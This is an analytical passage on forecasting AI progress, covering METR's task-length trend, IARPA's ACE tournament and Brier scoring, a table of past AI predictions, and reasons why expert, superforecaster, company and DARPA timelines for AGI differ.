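The AI Futures figure shows how much can depend on one trend. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In March 2026 it put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or seven doublings from 16. If the length doubles every 4.25 months, models would reach year-long tasks around late summer 2028. At METR's older estimate of seven months per doubling, they would reach them in spring 2030. Both dates assume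 that the trend continues, that success half the time is enough, and that a year-long software project is a fair sample of human work. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

The institute wrote in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Its panel's dates may therefore be too late.

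### IARPA's tournaments

IARPA has paid for some of the best-known research on forecasting. Statecraft's *How to Predict the Future* quotes Matheny's argument for this research: the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan cost trillions of dollars, so improving forecasting by even one percentage point could be worth tens of billions.

In 2011 IARPA began a tournament called Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), in which five research teams competed to predict world events. Over four years it asked nearly 500 questions, such as whether a country would leave the euro by a certain date. Most covered periods of between a month and a year. Each team recruited its own forecasters and sent IARPA a combined probability for every open question every day. IARPA scored the teams with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is

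score = 2 × (probability given − what happened)²

where "what happened" is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who gives 70 per cent to an event scores 0.18 if it happens and 0.98 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.5.

IARPA compared the teams with the plain average of a control group's forecasts, which they were meant to beat by 20 per cent in the first year and 50 per cent in the fourth. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who led the Good Judgment Project with Barbara Mellers, gives the results in *Superforecasting* (2015), written with Dan Gardner. The project beat the control group by 60 per cent in the first year and 78 per cent in the second, after which IARPA dropped the other teams. Brief training in probability improved accuracy by about 10 per cent. Grouping forecasters into teams and giving more weight to people with good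 records also helped.

The project also pushed its combined forecasts closer to 0 or 100 per cent. One formula for doing this changes a probability *p* to *p*² ÷ (*p*² + (1 − *p*)²), which turns 70 per cent into 84 per cent. The reasoning is that if several people each reach 70 per cent from different evidence, someone with all the evidence would be more confident. Doing the same with AGI forecasts would be risky because most forecasters look at the same few charts.

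Tetlock took part in ACE and had an interest in the result, but IARPA set the questions and kept the scores, so it is much stronger evidence than a funder's list of its own successes.

Two other IARPA programmes dealt with science and technology. FUSE, which began at about the same time, searched papers and patents for signs that a technical field was emerging. ForeST paid for SciCast, a public prediction market run from George Mason University with help from Charles Twardy, who had written about the cognitive decathlon. Forecasters could link its questions, so that news about one automatically changed the odds on another. SciCast closed in 2015, when IARPA's funding ended.

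Neither IARPA nor DARPA appears to have published an account of using these methods to choose or stop AI programmes. Matheny was directing IARPA when MICrONS began, but the agency did not publish a probability that the programme would reach its goals. DARPA had a particular reason to be wary of such methods, because in 2003 it had cancelled a prediction market about the Middle East after senators objected that people would be betting on terrorism.

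The methods reached AI policy by another route, through Matheny, who went on to found a research centre at Georgetown University. In 2020 the centre opened a forecasting site about technology and security. The site later moved to a University of Maryland laboratory that works for the Department of Defense.

Go/no-go milestones would make good tournament questions, because the outcome is usually clear and known within about two years. AGI is much less suitable, because a forecast for 2050 can't be scored until then, when most of the officials who used it will have retired. Skill at forecasting geopolitics also may not carry over to AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters for the chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Experts gave 8.6 per cent and superforecasters 2.3 per cent. Models from OpenAI and Google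 DeepMind reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Those forecasts have Brier scores of about 1.7 and 1.9, much worse than a forecast of 50 per cent would have received. This was only one question, but the superforecasters also underestimated other AI results in the same exercise.

### The record so far

| Date | Who | Judgement | Outcome by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | Air Force study group, in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* | Machines alone do much military problem solving by 1980 | Wrong |
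| 2016 | Grace and colleagues | 10% chance of machines better at every task by 2025 | Did not happen, as a 10% forecast would lead one to expect |
| 2016 | Grace and colleagues | Robot folds laundry at a shop worker's speed by about 2022 | Too early |
| 2016 | Grace and colleagues | Machine matches the best Putnam entrants by about 2050 | About 25 years too late |
| 2017 | JASON | Deep learning may affect AGI "only modestly" | Looks wrong |
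| 2019 | DARPA's Highnam | Learned systems not robust enough to rely on alone where safety is critical | Still largely true |
| 2022 | Superforecasters | 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025 | Happened in July 2025 |
| 2023 | Hassabis | Human-level AI perhaps a few years away | Open |
| 2023 | DARPA officials | Frontier progress slowing a little | Progress sped up from 2024 |
| 2026 | OpenAI | Automated AI researcher by March 2028 | Open |
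| 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AGI in 2050, if it arrives this century | Open |

The table is too short, and depends too much on which remarks people recorded, to support a ranking of the groups. It is, however, evidence against the idea that funders are always too cautious and companies are always right.

### Why do the judgements differ?

#### What each group judges

Defence officials have often been judging something other than general intelligence. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2019), a defence research centre, limited its study to "Narrow AI not General AI". Highnam told reporters that the word "intelligence" carried too much cultural baggage and that he preferred to think about computing systems. An official deciding whether a system is safe to put in an aircraft can reasonably be more pessimistic than an investor asking whether it will improve.

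The researchers' answers depended on the question, which supports this explanation, particularly the gap between 45 years for all tasks and 122 for all occupations. But another survey from the same period as Grace's doesn't fit. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, asked when a computer could do *most* professions as well as a typical person. That is a weaker standard, so it should be met sooner, yet Walsh's AI experts gave 2061 and his roboticists 2065, while the comparable figure for the stricter standard in the Grace survey was 2057. Fisher's statement that talk of imminent AGI was too optimistic also counts against the explanation, because she was disagreeing with people about the same subject.

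#### How far ahead they look

DARPA's short programmes explain the lack of dates well, but they explain the errors less well, because DARPA misjudged some things in the near future. The officials who thought in 2023 that progress was slowing were wrong within a year, much less than the length of a programme. DARPA has also looked further ahead when asked, as in the ten-year schedule of its 1983 plan.

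The researchers whom Grace surveyed were thinking about the long run and had no programme to finish, but they still expected the Putnam result a generation later than it came. This suggests that short horizons were not the main problem.

#### What they stand to gain

Companies raise money by persuading investors that powerful AI is close, and researchers who have chosen to work on AGI presumably think it is achievable. In a 2012–13 survey reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), the median respondent gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by some date between 2040 and 2050. Walsh noted that 72 of the 170 respondents had attended a conference on AGI. *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a 2019 paper that reviews the earlier surveys, reports that the AGI groups gave the shortest timelines.

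DARPA has the opposite incentive. It can't afford to train the largest models and tries not to repeat what industry is doing, so it has a motive to believe that the important problems are the ones that scale will not solve. But its incentives do not always favour caution. When it needed money from Congress in 1983, the dates it forecast were too early. Because incentives could explain both early and late dates, the dates alone are not enough to show that incentives shaped them.

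There is also some direct evidence against the view that financial interest explains the companies' early dates. Metaculus forecasters gain nothing from an early date, yet their forecasts are much closer to the companies' than to those of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts. Kokotajlo left OpenAI without promising not to criticise it, expecting to lose most of his family's wealth as a result, and he continued to forecast rapid progress. Hassabis had commercial reasons to keep saying "a few years", but by March 2025 he was saying five to ten years, according to Straight Arrow News' *AI matching human intelligence ‘five to ten years away’*.

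#### What they can see

Company staff use models months before anyone else. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it the following March. In October 2026 it published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, so its staff had presumably known for some time about abilities that outsiders could only guess at. DARPA officials admitted in 2023 that they lacked "full transparency" about how Google was adding planning to its forthcoming Gemini model. Of the 17 people who briefed JASON in 2016, only Peter Norvig of Google came from a company.

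Early access clearly helps with predictions about next year, but it is a much weaker explanation for a gap of twenty years. If the length of task that AI can manage doubles every four months, someone with seven months' early access has seen models handle tasks about 3.4 times as long as public models can, but is still only seven months closer to AGI. The most important evidence for scaling was also public, since OpenAI published its measurements and described GPT-3 in 2020. DARPA's leaders had visited Google in January 2019 to exchange accounts of their research.

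ACE also gives reason to doubt that privileged information guarantees an advantage. A later comparison found that the Good Judgment Project's best method was about a third more accurate than a prediction market inside the intelligence agencies, even though the market's users could read classified reports. The two also combined forecasts in different ways, so the result doesn't show that classified information is useless.

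None of the four explanations accounts for one of the largest differences in the record. In 2016, researchers with first degrees from Asia gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence within 30 years, while those with first degrees from North America gave the same odds within 74 years. Both groups answered the same questions over the same horizons, published at the same conferences, and mostly worked at universities. Neither seniority nor citation count predicted their answers.
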